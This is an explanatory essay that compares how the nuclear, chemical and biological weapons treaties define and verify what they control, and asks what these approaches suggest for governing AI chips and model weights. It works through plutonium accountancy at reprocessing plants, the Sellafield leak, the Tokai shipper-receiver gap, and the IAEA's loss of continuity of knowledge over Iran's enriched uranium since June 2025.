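# Counting material or judging purpose: nuclear safeguards, the chemical and biological weapons bans, and the control of AI

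## Two ways to say what a weapons treaty controls

Governments had to decide which objects the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would cover, and they decided differently for each. A can of plutonium and a cylinder of chlorine show the difference. Suppose the can is in a civil nuclear plant, in a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons. International inspectors weigh it, measure the radiation coming through its walls and compare the results with the plant's records. They do this whether the owner plans to make reactor fuel or a bomb, because they are checking how much plutonium there is and where it is.

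A chlorine cylinder at a waterworks is an ordinary supply, and no international inspector weighs it. The same gas is a chemical weapon when someone releases it against people. Modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine against Allied lines near Ypres in Belgium, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that attackers have used chlorine again in recent years and that industry worldwide still depends on it. No treaty bans the gas. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the law prohibits certain purposes, not the chemical itself. Whether the cylinder is lawful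 depends on what its holder intends to do with it.

Treaty drafters can also name particular substances in a list and attach duties to them. An official can apply the list without guessing at anyone's intentions, but it doesn't cover substances the drafters left out. Real treaties combine the three tests of quantity, list and purpose.

### The three treaties

Governments signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970 (International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1970), and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The treaty divides states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (text in United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Those that had may not transfer nuclear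 weapons to anyone or help states without them to get them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA checks that this material stays in peaceful use. The material of most concern is fissile material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosive.

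The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* counts 193 parties; Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Parties undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that the ban applies even to a state that has come under chemical attack. The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, is based in The Hague and has a staff of about 500, who receive declarations from the parties and inspect their sites. According to the OPCW, all declared stockpiles have been destroyed.

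The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older and much shorter than the chemical treaty. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975 and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The BWC added bans on developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring them. Under the treaty, an agent counts as a weapon rather than a laboratory sample if peaceful purposes do not justify its type and quantity. The BWC has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Otherwise, each party judges the others' compliance with whatever resources it has, as *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains.

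### Where the methods mix

None of the three treaties relies purely on counting material or purely on judging purpose. The central promise of the NPT concerns an act, the making of a weapon. The text sets no limit on how much plutonium a party may own, and Article IV protects the right to produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Inspectors count material under the article on safeguards, whose stated aim is to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA bases this work on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. A party may hold many times that amount without breaking any rule, provided it has declared the material and the inspectors can account for it. So the treaty is also about purpose, although its drafters gave the inspectors material to measure instead.

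The CWC mixes all three tests. It defines a weapon by what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a banned weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that this applies even to chemicals on no list. The convention also has three schedules of chemicals, which set duties to declare and to admit inspectors, and it uses quantity thresholds. Equipment counts as a "chemical weapons production facility", which a state must declare and destroy, if it makes a chemical that has weapons potential and no lawful use in the country above one tonne a year. A plant with the capacity to make less than one tonne falls outside that definition. According to the U.S. government, the drafters wanted to cover future weapons chemicals as well as familiar ones while exempting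 laboratories that make insignificant amounts for research.

A broad legal definition does not guarantee equally broad verification. The U.S. government stresses that the definition determines what is a weapon, whatever the schedules contain, but predicts that most parties will look to the schedules anyway. This was one government's prediction, not a survey of what states later did, but the treaty's structure makes it plausible. The verification annex in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets separate declaration and inspection rules for each schedule and for other chemical production plants. Chlorine is on no schedule. For such chemicals, the OPCW suggests measures that governments could take domestically, including reporting requirements, export controls and codes of practice.

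The main difference is in what inspectors routinely check. IAEA inspectors compare amounts of nuclear material with accounting records. OPCW inspectors compare a site with what the state has declared about it, and the schedules largely determine which sites they visit. There are no equivalent visits for biological agents. Budgets give a rough idea of how far apart the three are. According to an article published by IDSA (2023), an Indian defence research institute, the IAEA spent more than $166 million on nuclear verification in 2022, and the OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections. The entire BWC budget for 2023 was $2.1 million. It paid for meetings and a four-person support unit, which organises the meetings and handles the information that states exchange to build confidence, but not for any inspections.

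Governments have long known about this gap. When the support unit opened in 2007, UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) noted that the nuclear and chemical regimes had established organisations to oversee them, while the biological regime had none. A working group of BWC parties is discussing verification again and is to report to a review conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington.

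### Chips, compute and weights

Some researchers and officials now want to apply arrangements of this kind to artificial intelligence, and their proposals use a handful of technical terms.

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers together with a fairly short program that uses them. Training is the process that finds the numbers. The program makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Almost all the work is multiplication and addition. Developers run it on AI chips, processors that carry out thousands of these operations at once, and they link the chips into clusters so that many can work on one model. "Compute" means this processing power, whether developers use it to train a model or to run it afterwards.

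The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. The two stand to each other as distance does to speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them working for 100 days could therefore perform, at the very most,

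10<sup>4</sup> chips × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds ≈ 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Real runs fall well short of the maximum, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is misleading. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total processing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is convenient but a little crude, because it ignores memory and the links between chips, and because the ratio between two chips can change with the number format.

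Training produces the model weights, which are learned numbers stored as files. Anyone with the files and suitable chips can run the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Some developers keep their weights on guarded servers, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that compare chips to fissile material reason roughly as follows. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning usable for peaceful and hostile ends. Software is hard to monitor, but advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a government that controls the chips has some control over what people can build with them. Sastry and colleagues (2024),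 one of the works reviewed, develop this into a programme of "compute governance". Baker (2023), another, argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control, if negotiators concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

The same literature also contains objections. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium. Controlling chips may also matter much less once somebody releases trained weights. Sastry and colleagues, who favour the hardware approach, concede that nuclear history has no direct parallel for this. Other critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. This objection weakens the case for plutonium as a model more than the case for chlorine, since the chemical industry also supplies the whole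 economy. But Hatz searched only for works that draw on the nuclear domain, so her review cannot settle whether the chemical or biological treaties would be a better model. Her defence of the nuclear comparison is modest. She thinks it is useful even where it breaks down, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is itself informative.

### Five questions to put to any object

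Comparing particular properties of objects is easier than comparing whole technologies. Five questions cover most of the differences between the can and the cylinder, and they apply equally well to a chip, a cluster, a file of weights or a piece of dangerous knowledge.

Counting an object requires units that stay the same from one visit to the next and a way for an outsider to confirm the number without taking the owner's word. Plutonium can be weighed, and inspectors can confirm what a sealed can contains by measuring its radiation from outside. The count must also be complete. Inspectors can verify every can in a declared store and still know nothing about a store that nobody declared.

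A material is easier to count if it is hard to make. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and separating it from the spent fuel takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. Few places can do this, so inspectors can watch them. Chlorine, by contrast, can be made by passing a current through salt water. When many people can make a material, records from the known producers are a poor guide to how much of it exists.

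Some things move when they change hands, while others are copied. Stealing plutonium leaves less behind, so careful accounting can show the loss, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Microbes are harder to classify because a laboratory can give away a vial and grow a replacement.

An inspector can sometimes tell what a material is for from the material itself. A tonne of nerve agent leaves little doubt, and the one-tonne rule in the CWC relies on there being chemicals whose purpose is this clear. A tonne of chlorine gives almost no indication of its purpose. Plutonium is also ambiguous because the same material may go into a reactor or a bomb, so the NPT puts all plutonium in peaceful use under safeguards, whether or not anyone suspects a weapons purpose.

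A threshold makes sense only if the danger grows with the amount. A nuclear bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, and the attack at Ypres took more than a hundred tonnes of chlorine. But a few drops of culture can be enough to grow a large stock of a microbe. For AI, chips and weights need to be considered separately. Twice as many chips can do up to twice the arithmetic in a day, while a second copy of a weights file contains nothing that was missing from the first.

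## Accounting for plutonium at a reprocessing plant

At most reactors the nuclear material is easy to count. Fuel arrives as assemblies, bundles of metal rods with uranium sealed inside, and leaves some years later in the same form. An inspector can count the assemblies and identify each one. At a reprocessing plant, workers chop up the used assemblies, dissolve the fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium that formed in the reactor. There are then no separate objects to count until the plutonium is back in containers, so the operator has to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has a small error. A large reprocessing plant separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1% would be about 80 kg, and the IAEA would like to know if 8 kg is missing.

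### How much, and how soon

Inspectors rely mainly on material accountancy, which means keeping and checking a measured balance of what enters, leaves and remains in a defined area. The IAEA (2014) promised to keep accountancy at the core of safeguards even as it began planning inspections country by country.

The agency uses an amount, called the significant quantity (SQ), and a time for each kind of nuclear material. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary lists the current SQ values as 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. Uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and weapons depend on, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and 20% or more of highly enriched uranium. The 75 kg refers to the uranium-235 alone, so it corresponds to 1,500 kg of uranium at 5% enrichment. The values allow for losses in processing,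 and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. To estimate this, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built the workshops, tested the processes and finished all the non-nuclear parts. Inspectors try to detect any sudden removal within a set period, called the timeliness goal. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) quotes these goals from an earlier edition of the glossary. They apply to states where the agency has not concluded that undeclared nuclear activities are absent; in other states, it may allow itself more time.

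| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
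| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

An advisory group of technical experts proposed the original numbers in 1977. According to Cochran, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. He found the one-month goal for separated plutonium puzzling, since by the agency's own estimate a state could finish the parts in well under a month. He also thought a month was too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would still have to write a report and its board would have to refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

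Inspectors have not always met the goals. In 2000 they fully met the quantity goal at 88% and the timeliness goal at 85% of 276 facilities with plutonium or other material directly usable in weapons, according to the Washington research institute FDD (2017).

### Measuring the plant from end to end

Before a plant opens, its owner hands over the design, and inspectors check the building against it, because an undeclared pipe could carry plutonium past every instrument. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where people can measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside. A reprocessing plant might have one for the pond where spent fuel waits, one for the chemical process and one for the plutonium store. Within each zone, the agency chooses key measurement points, such as a tank or a weighing station, where the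 material is in a measurable form.

In the pond, the fuel is still in whole assemblies. Spent fuel makes the water around it glow blue, and inspectors look at the glow through a special viewer to tell real fuel from dummies. The plutonium figure at this stage is the reactor operator's calculation from the power the fuel produced, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside an intact rod.

Workers then cut up the rods and drop the pieces into nitric acid, as Nuclear Engineering International describes for a British plant. The fuel dissolves into a highly radioactive liquor. Centrifuges remove bits of steel from the liquor, which then runs into an accountancy tank, where the plant properly measures its intake. The operator reads the volume and takes a sample for the laboratory. Volume multiplied by concentration gives the amount of plutonium. To find the concentration, chemists can add a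 known quantity of a rare plutonium isotope to the sample and measure the isotope proportions in the mixture. If they find fifty atoms of the fuel's plutonium for each atom they added, the sample contained about fifty times the quantity they added.

The chemical process separates the liquor into plutonium, uranium and waste. Plutonium commonly leaves as an oxide powder in cans, and the operator weighs the powder and analyses samples. An inspector can check a closed can by counting the neutrons that come through its walls.

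The operator records every receipt, shipment and discard in a ledger, batch by batch, in grams of plutonium. A national authority compiles reports from the ledger and sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Inspectors compare the reports with the ledger, and the ledger with the weighing records and laboratory results it is based on. IAEA staff also match each shipment from one area with a receipt in another.

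Since an operator could remove plutonium and leave the ledger unchanged, inspectors also make measurements of their own. They can't measure every can, so they take a random sample. The IAEA calculates its size with the formula

n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

where N is the number of cans, β is the risk of missing a loss that the inspectors are willing to accept, and D is the number of cans from which someone must have taken material. Suppose that a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, the inspectors must check 219 cans. If a 50% chance is enough, they need 80.

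A more careful person might take 200 grams from each of forty cans. A sample of 28 cans would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, but the inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect a 10% shortfall, whereas any simple detector will detect an empty can. Inspectors therefore use quick measurements on many cans and slower, more exact ones on a few. They may also visit several sites at once, so that nobody can fill a gap in one store with cans borrowed from another.

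Once inspectors have measured a can, they can put it behind a seal and leave a camera running. A seal does little to keep people out, but opening it leaves evidence. Electronic seals have a loop, often of optical fibre, and a circuit that logs each opening. Seals and cameras give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that allows them to keep relying on an earlier measurement. If the record breaks, as it did in Iran after inspectors lost access in 2025, they have to measure again. They also have to do so after an unexplained alarm, because a broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that anyone took anything.

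These inspections take many people. The standard safeguards agreement limits routine inspection at a plutonium plant to 30 person-days a year multiplied by the square root of the plant's annual throughput or stock in kilograms, whichever is larger. For 8,000 kg the limit is about 2,700 person-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day of the year.

### Material unaccounted for

To close the accounts, the operator empties as much of the equipment as possible and measures all the plutonium on hand. Operators typically do this once a year. The difference between what the books say should be present and what is measured is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

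MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose the process area started the year with 300 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg and sent out 7,950 kg as product and waste. It should then hold 350 kg. If the operator finds only 330 kg, the MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF would mean an apparent gain. The same calculation works for any stock that people can measure or count, including AI chips.

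In a store of sealed items the MUF should be zero, and inspectors treat anything else as a mistake or worse. In a plant that handles liquids and powders they expect some difference, because plutonium coats the inside of pipes and collects in filters. The operator estimates this amount from models of the equipment, and may not recover some of it until workers dismantle the plant. Plutonium in waste is even harder to measure, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% for separate waste stores. Some plutonium is also lost to radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so nearly 5% of it turns into another element each year, and the operator has to deduct this from the books.

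The remaining differences come from ordinary measurement error, which can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from one reading to the next and tend to cancel out over many readings. A systematic error is the same each time. If the scale on a tank reads half a percent too high, the average of a thousand readings will still be half a percent too high, and the operator can find the error only by checking the scale against a known standard.

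An operator can try to hide a removal of plutonium in two ways. One is to keep accurate records, so that the missing plutonium becomes part of the material unaccounted for (MUF), and hope that inspectors blame measurement error. The other is to falsify the records. The MUF may then show no loss, but the cans contain less than the recorded amount, and inspectors' measurements can reveal the shortfall. The IAEA therefore tests both the MUF and the difference between the operator's records and the inspectors' measurements. It also computes its own MUF from those measurements and checks entries for waste and losses, which an operator could use to make the books balance.

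### How large a loss would stand out

How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed depends on the standard error of the MUF, which measures the typical size of the measurement error. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, a figure based on operating experience in the 1970s.

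According to Cochran, spent fuel from ordinary power reactors contains about 1% plutonium, and some commercial plants can process about 800 tonnes of this fuel a year. That much fuel contains about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A standard error of 1% on this amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The inspectors need a threshold above which they will treat the MUF as a possible loss. If it is too low, they will often raise false alarms, which are expensive for the plant and embarrassing for the country. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years and the errors are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 132 kg.

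A loss of exactly 132 kg would cross the line only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 SQ

The chances for smaller losses follow from the same calculation.

| True loss in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
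|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

If someone removed one significant quantity over the year, the inspectors would be barely more likely to raise the alarm than if nothing were missing. Allowing fewer false alarms makes detection even harder. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the example given in the IAEA's glossary, the loss needed for a 95% chance of detection rises to about 318 kg.

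Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at between 0.5% and 1% of throughput. With a standard error of 0.5%, the detectable loss falls by half, from 263 kg to about 130 kg, or 16 SQ. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would need a standard error of about 0.03%. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% even at uranium enrichment plants, the most accurate on its list. An annual balance alone therefore cannot meet the agency's aim of detecting the loss of one significant quantity from a plant this large.

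### Closing the books more often

A plant that separates 8,000 kg a year handles about 667 kg in a month. If the standard error is still 1%, or 6.7 kg, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of 22 kg, which is less than three significant quantities. This is the argument for near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps a running estimate of the plutonium in each piece of equipment, with its uncertainty, and shares these figures with the IAEA almost immediately.

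Monthly testing also produces more false alarms. If each of the twelve tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. To keep the risk at 5% for the whole year, inspectors must make each test much less likely to give a false alarm, which raises the detectable loss from 22 kg to about 29 kg.

Stock in the pipes is another obstacle. The plant is still running when the month ends, so the operator has to estimate how much plutonium is inside it, and the error in that estimate is no smaller when the accounting period is shorter. Suppose each estimate of the stock has a standard error of 5 kg. Even with the original 5% test, the detectable monthly loss is then about 32 kg instead of 22 kg. Weekly balances would lower the detectable loss only to about 24 kg, although less than a quarter of the monthly amount passes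 through in a week.

Frequent balances are also less effective against someone who removes a little plutonium at a time. To detect such losses, inspectors add up the monthly results. If the monthly errors of 6.7 kg are all random, they partly cancel, and the standard error for the year is 23 kg. Inspectors could then detect a total loss of 76 kg. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated tank, they add up to 80 kg, and the detectable loss is again 263 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the gain depends heavily on calibration. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported a wide range of views on whether the agency should work harder on speed or on sensitivity. Monthly balances clearly improve speed, but their effect on sensitivity to slow losses may be small.

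Cochran argued that a state with a large reprocessing plant could remove a significant quantity in about a month without detection. Under the assumptions used here, and leaving aside the error in the stock, a monthly balance would have about a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm. That is a poor result for the inspectors, but the risk might still make a government hesitate, and the IAEA's objectives include deterrence through the risk of early detection.

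Seals, cameras and radiation monitors add a separate chance of detection. Plutonium has to leave the process area through some opening, and the agency can put detectors at the openings that matter. Suppose the accounts have a one-in-three chance of exposing a removal and the monitors, independently, have a four-in-five chance. Together they have an 87% chance of detecting it. The four-in-five figure is the less reliable of the two. Engineers can test a weighing scale against standards and state its error, but it is much harder to estimate the chance that a camera will catch an insider who has had months to study it.

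These measures apply only at declared plants. In the 1990s, after the IAEA discovered undeclared material at undeclared locations in states that had accepted full safeguards, it began to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium that the declared work does not explain.

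### A leak at Sellafield and a gap at Tokai

In 2005 a leak caused a large discrepancy in the accounts of the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England, which dissolved spent fuel for customers in Japan and Europe. A pipe inside a heavily shielded cell had begun to fail. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, liquor collected on the floor of the cell for months, and the leak grew worse when the pipe broke in January 2005. In April the accountants calculated that the plant's output did not match its input. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

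Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a British case study of the accident, explains that the liquor had been on its way to the accountancy tank. The plutonium therefore escaped before the plant measured it. The volume lost was three and a half times the tank's capacity, yet a balance that began at the tank would have looked normal. To see the loss, somebody had to compare the tank's contents with the calculated contents of the fuel that had gone into the acid.

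The British nuclear inspectorate found that the leak began before 28 August 2004, some eight months before its discovery, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. The operating company similarly estimated that the pipe might have been failing for four months before it broke in January, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Initial Thorp investigation shows opportunities were missed*. The company shut the plant down on 18 April. The next day staff lowered a camera into the cell and saw the liquor, as Process Engineering's *‘Complacency’ exacerbated Thorp leak* (2005) describes. The company's own inquiry found that more than a month had passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown, and that staff could have recognised the leak earlier.

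The plant's safety case had assumed that staff would find such a leak within a few days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. The inspectorate blamed the delay partly on a failure to maintain the leak-detection equipment, and described "an alarm-tolerant culture" (quoted in The Independent's *Damning report reveals series of safety lapses at Sellafield*). In *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency*, the US Department of Energy (2005) told its staff that operators had made matters worse by failing to monitor the process indicators. A court fined the British company £500,000, and regulators did not permit a restart until January 2007.

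The accident is evidence both for and against accountancy. The accounts led people to a loss that other instruments and routines had not brought to their attention. But eight months is far longer than the three-month timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel. That goal is only a comparison here, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA applies safeguards there only at plants it selects from a list the government offers. Also, no one was trying to hide the loss. In the worked example, an annual balance has a 64% chance of revealing a loss of 160 kg, so even a discrepancy this large might not stand out from measurement error.

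A gap at the Tokai plant in Japan built up much more slowly, over some 25 years of operation. In January 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than calculations had predicted, or about 26 significant quantities. When one site sends plutonium to another, their figures seldom agree exactly, and the IAEA calls the gap a shipper-receiver difference. At a reprocessing plant the sender's figure is the reactor operator's calculation and the receiver's comes from a measurement, so the two can differ for reasons unrelated to theft. The officials later attributed most of the Tokai gap to causes such as plutonium in the waste and radioactive decay. A systematic error produces small differences in the same direction each year, and inspectors may notice it only when they add up the figures for many years.

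Japan's next plant, at Rokkasho, is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about the same capacity as the plant in the worked example. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion again, to the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

### Is eight kilograms too much?

The calculations so far use the IAEA's significant quantity, which some specialists think is too high. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were not technically defensible and proposed cutting them to about an eighth of the IAEA's figures. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that the department makes different assumptions about the adversary.

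Moore thinks much of the dispute rests on a misreading of the significant quantity. In his account, planners use the number to decide what kind of inspections a facility needs and how often, so that nobody can remove that much material between two visits. He rejects the common descriptions of it as roughly what one bomb needs or as the minimum for a bomb. If the IAEA halved the figure for plutonium, inspectors would have to come about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among the member states that fund it.

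This reply is about cost and doesn't show that 8 kg is safe, as Moore says himself. He writes that if a state could make a weapon with less than the significant quantity, there is arguably a "hole" in the system, which governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

His doubling is also only a rough guide. The agency ties how often it visits to its timeliness goals, which depend on the kind of material and not on how many kilograms count as significant. But a lower figure would mean more work at each visit. In the store with 500 cans, someone who wanted 4 kg would have to empty only two of them, and the inspectors would need to check 342 cans instead of 219 for the same 90% chance. If the figure were an eighth of its present level, they would need to check 450, nearly all of them.

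A large reprocessing plant is different because measurement error limits how small a loss inspectors can detect. Cutting the significant quantity from 8 kg to 4 kg would turn the 263 kg in the worked example from 33 significant quantities into 66, but it would not make the tank readings more accurate. Critics of the 8 kg figure have their best case at stores of cans and fuel assemblies, where inspectors could meet a stricter goal if governments paid for the extra work. At a plant like THORP, the agency and the operator would probably get more from spending the same money on calibration, better estimates of the plutonium in the pipes, and people who follow up a discrepancy in the week it appears.

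## Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

Most of Iran's enriched uranium was in a form that operators keep in closed cylinders. These are much easier to measure than the plutonium in THORP's pipes and tanks, but inspectors can't get to them. Before June 2025, inspectors worked in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA therefore has a detailed figure for one day in June 2025 and very little information about what has happened to the uranium since.

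### The last figure

On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board. Of this, 834.4 kg was in other chemical forms and 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants feed into centrifuges as a gas. The hexafluoride contained 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

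The first amount converts into significant quantities (SQ) of 25 kg of uranium-235 as follows:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 SQ

The same calculation works for the rest of the hexafluoride, but the divisor is 75 kg for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The results are upper limits because the agency gives each enrichment level as "up to" a percentage.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
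|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 0.5 (1.5 if it counts as highly enriched) |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The lower-enriched material may well contain more uranium-235 in total than the 60% material, but it is less urgent because a state would have to enrich it much further. Weapons designers generally want uranium enriched to about 90%, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60%.

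The figure of 440.9 kg is partly an estimate. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from what Iran had told it and from the plants' past operating records. Those 8 kg contain up to 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty is small relative to the whole stock.

### How the record broke

After a gap in continuity of knowledge, an old measurement shows only what was in a cylinder on the day of the measurement. In Iran the gap began with the bombing. Inspectors stopped field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to the IAEA (2025). By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all of them. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attacks affected seven facilities that had contained declared nuclear material, and Iran has neither reported on the condition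 of that material nor let inspectors back in to check it.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the gap in verification had exceeded the one-month timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium by the end of July 2025, when the agency told Iran that verification was overdue. By November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months, which also exceeded the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium.

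Inspectors regained access to undamaged sites, and by late February 2026 they had visited all of them at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction that had no nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its work a second time. Since then it has inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for inspection. Before the war, Iran stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Early in 2026, the agency's analysts saw vehicles regularly coming and going near the entrance but could not tell what they were carrying. In June 2026, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted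 nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That may be right, but nobody has confirmed it by measurement.

### What the agency can conclude

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". This means the agency does not know whether Iran diverted any uranium. Inspectors have no evidence that any of it has left peaceful use, which they would need to say that Iran had diverted it. They also cannot rule out diversion, because they have neither found the uranium nor kept an unbroken record of it. The Iranian news site Tabnak makes the same point in its introduction to a condensed Persian version of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Tabnak has an obvious interest in that reading, but the wording of the finding supports it.

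Inspectors need four figures to calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF), and they have only the opening stock of 60% uranium. They don't know whether Iran has enriched any more or moved any out, and they have not measured what is left. Nobody can calculate the MUF until inspectors take a new inventory. The 440.9 kg is therefore not "unaccounted for" in the technical sense, which would imply that inspectors had looked for it and found nothing.

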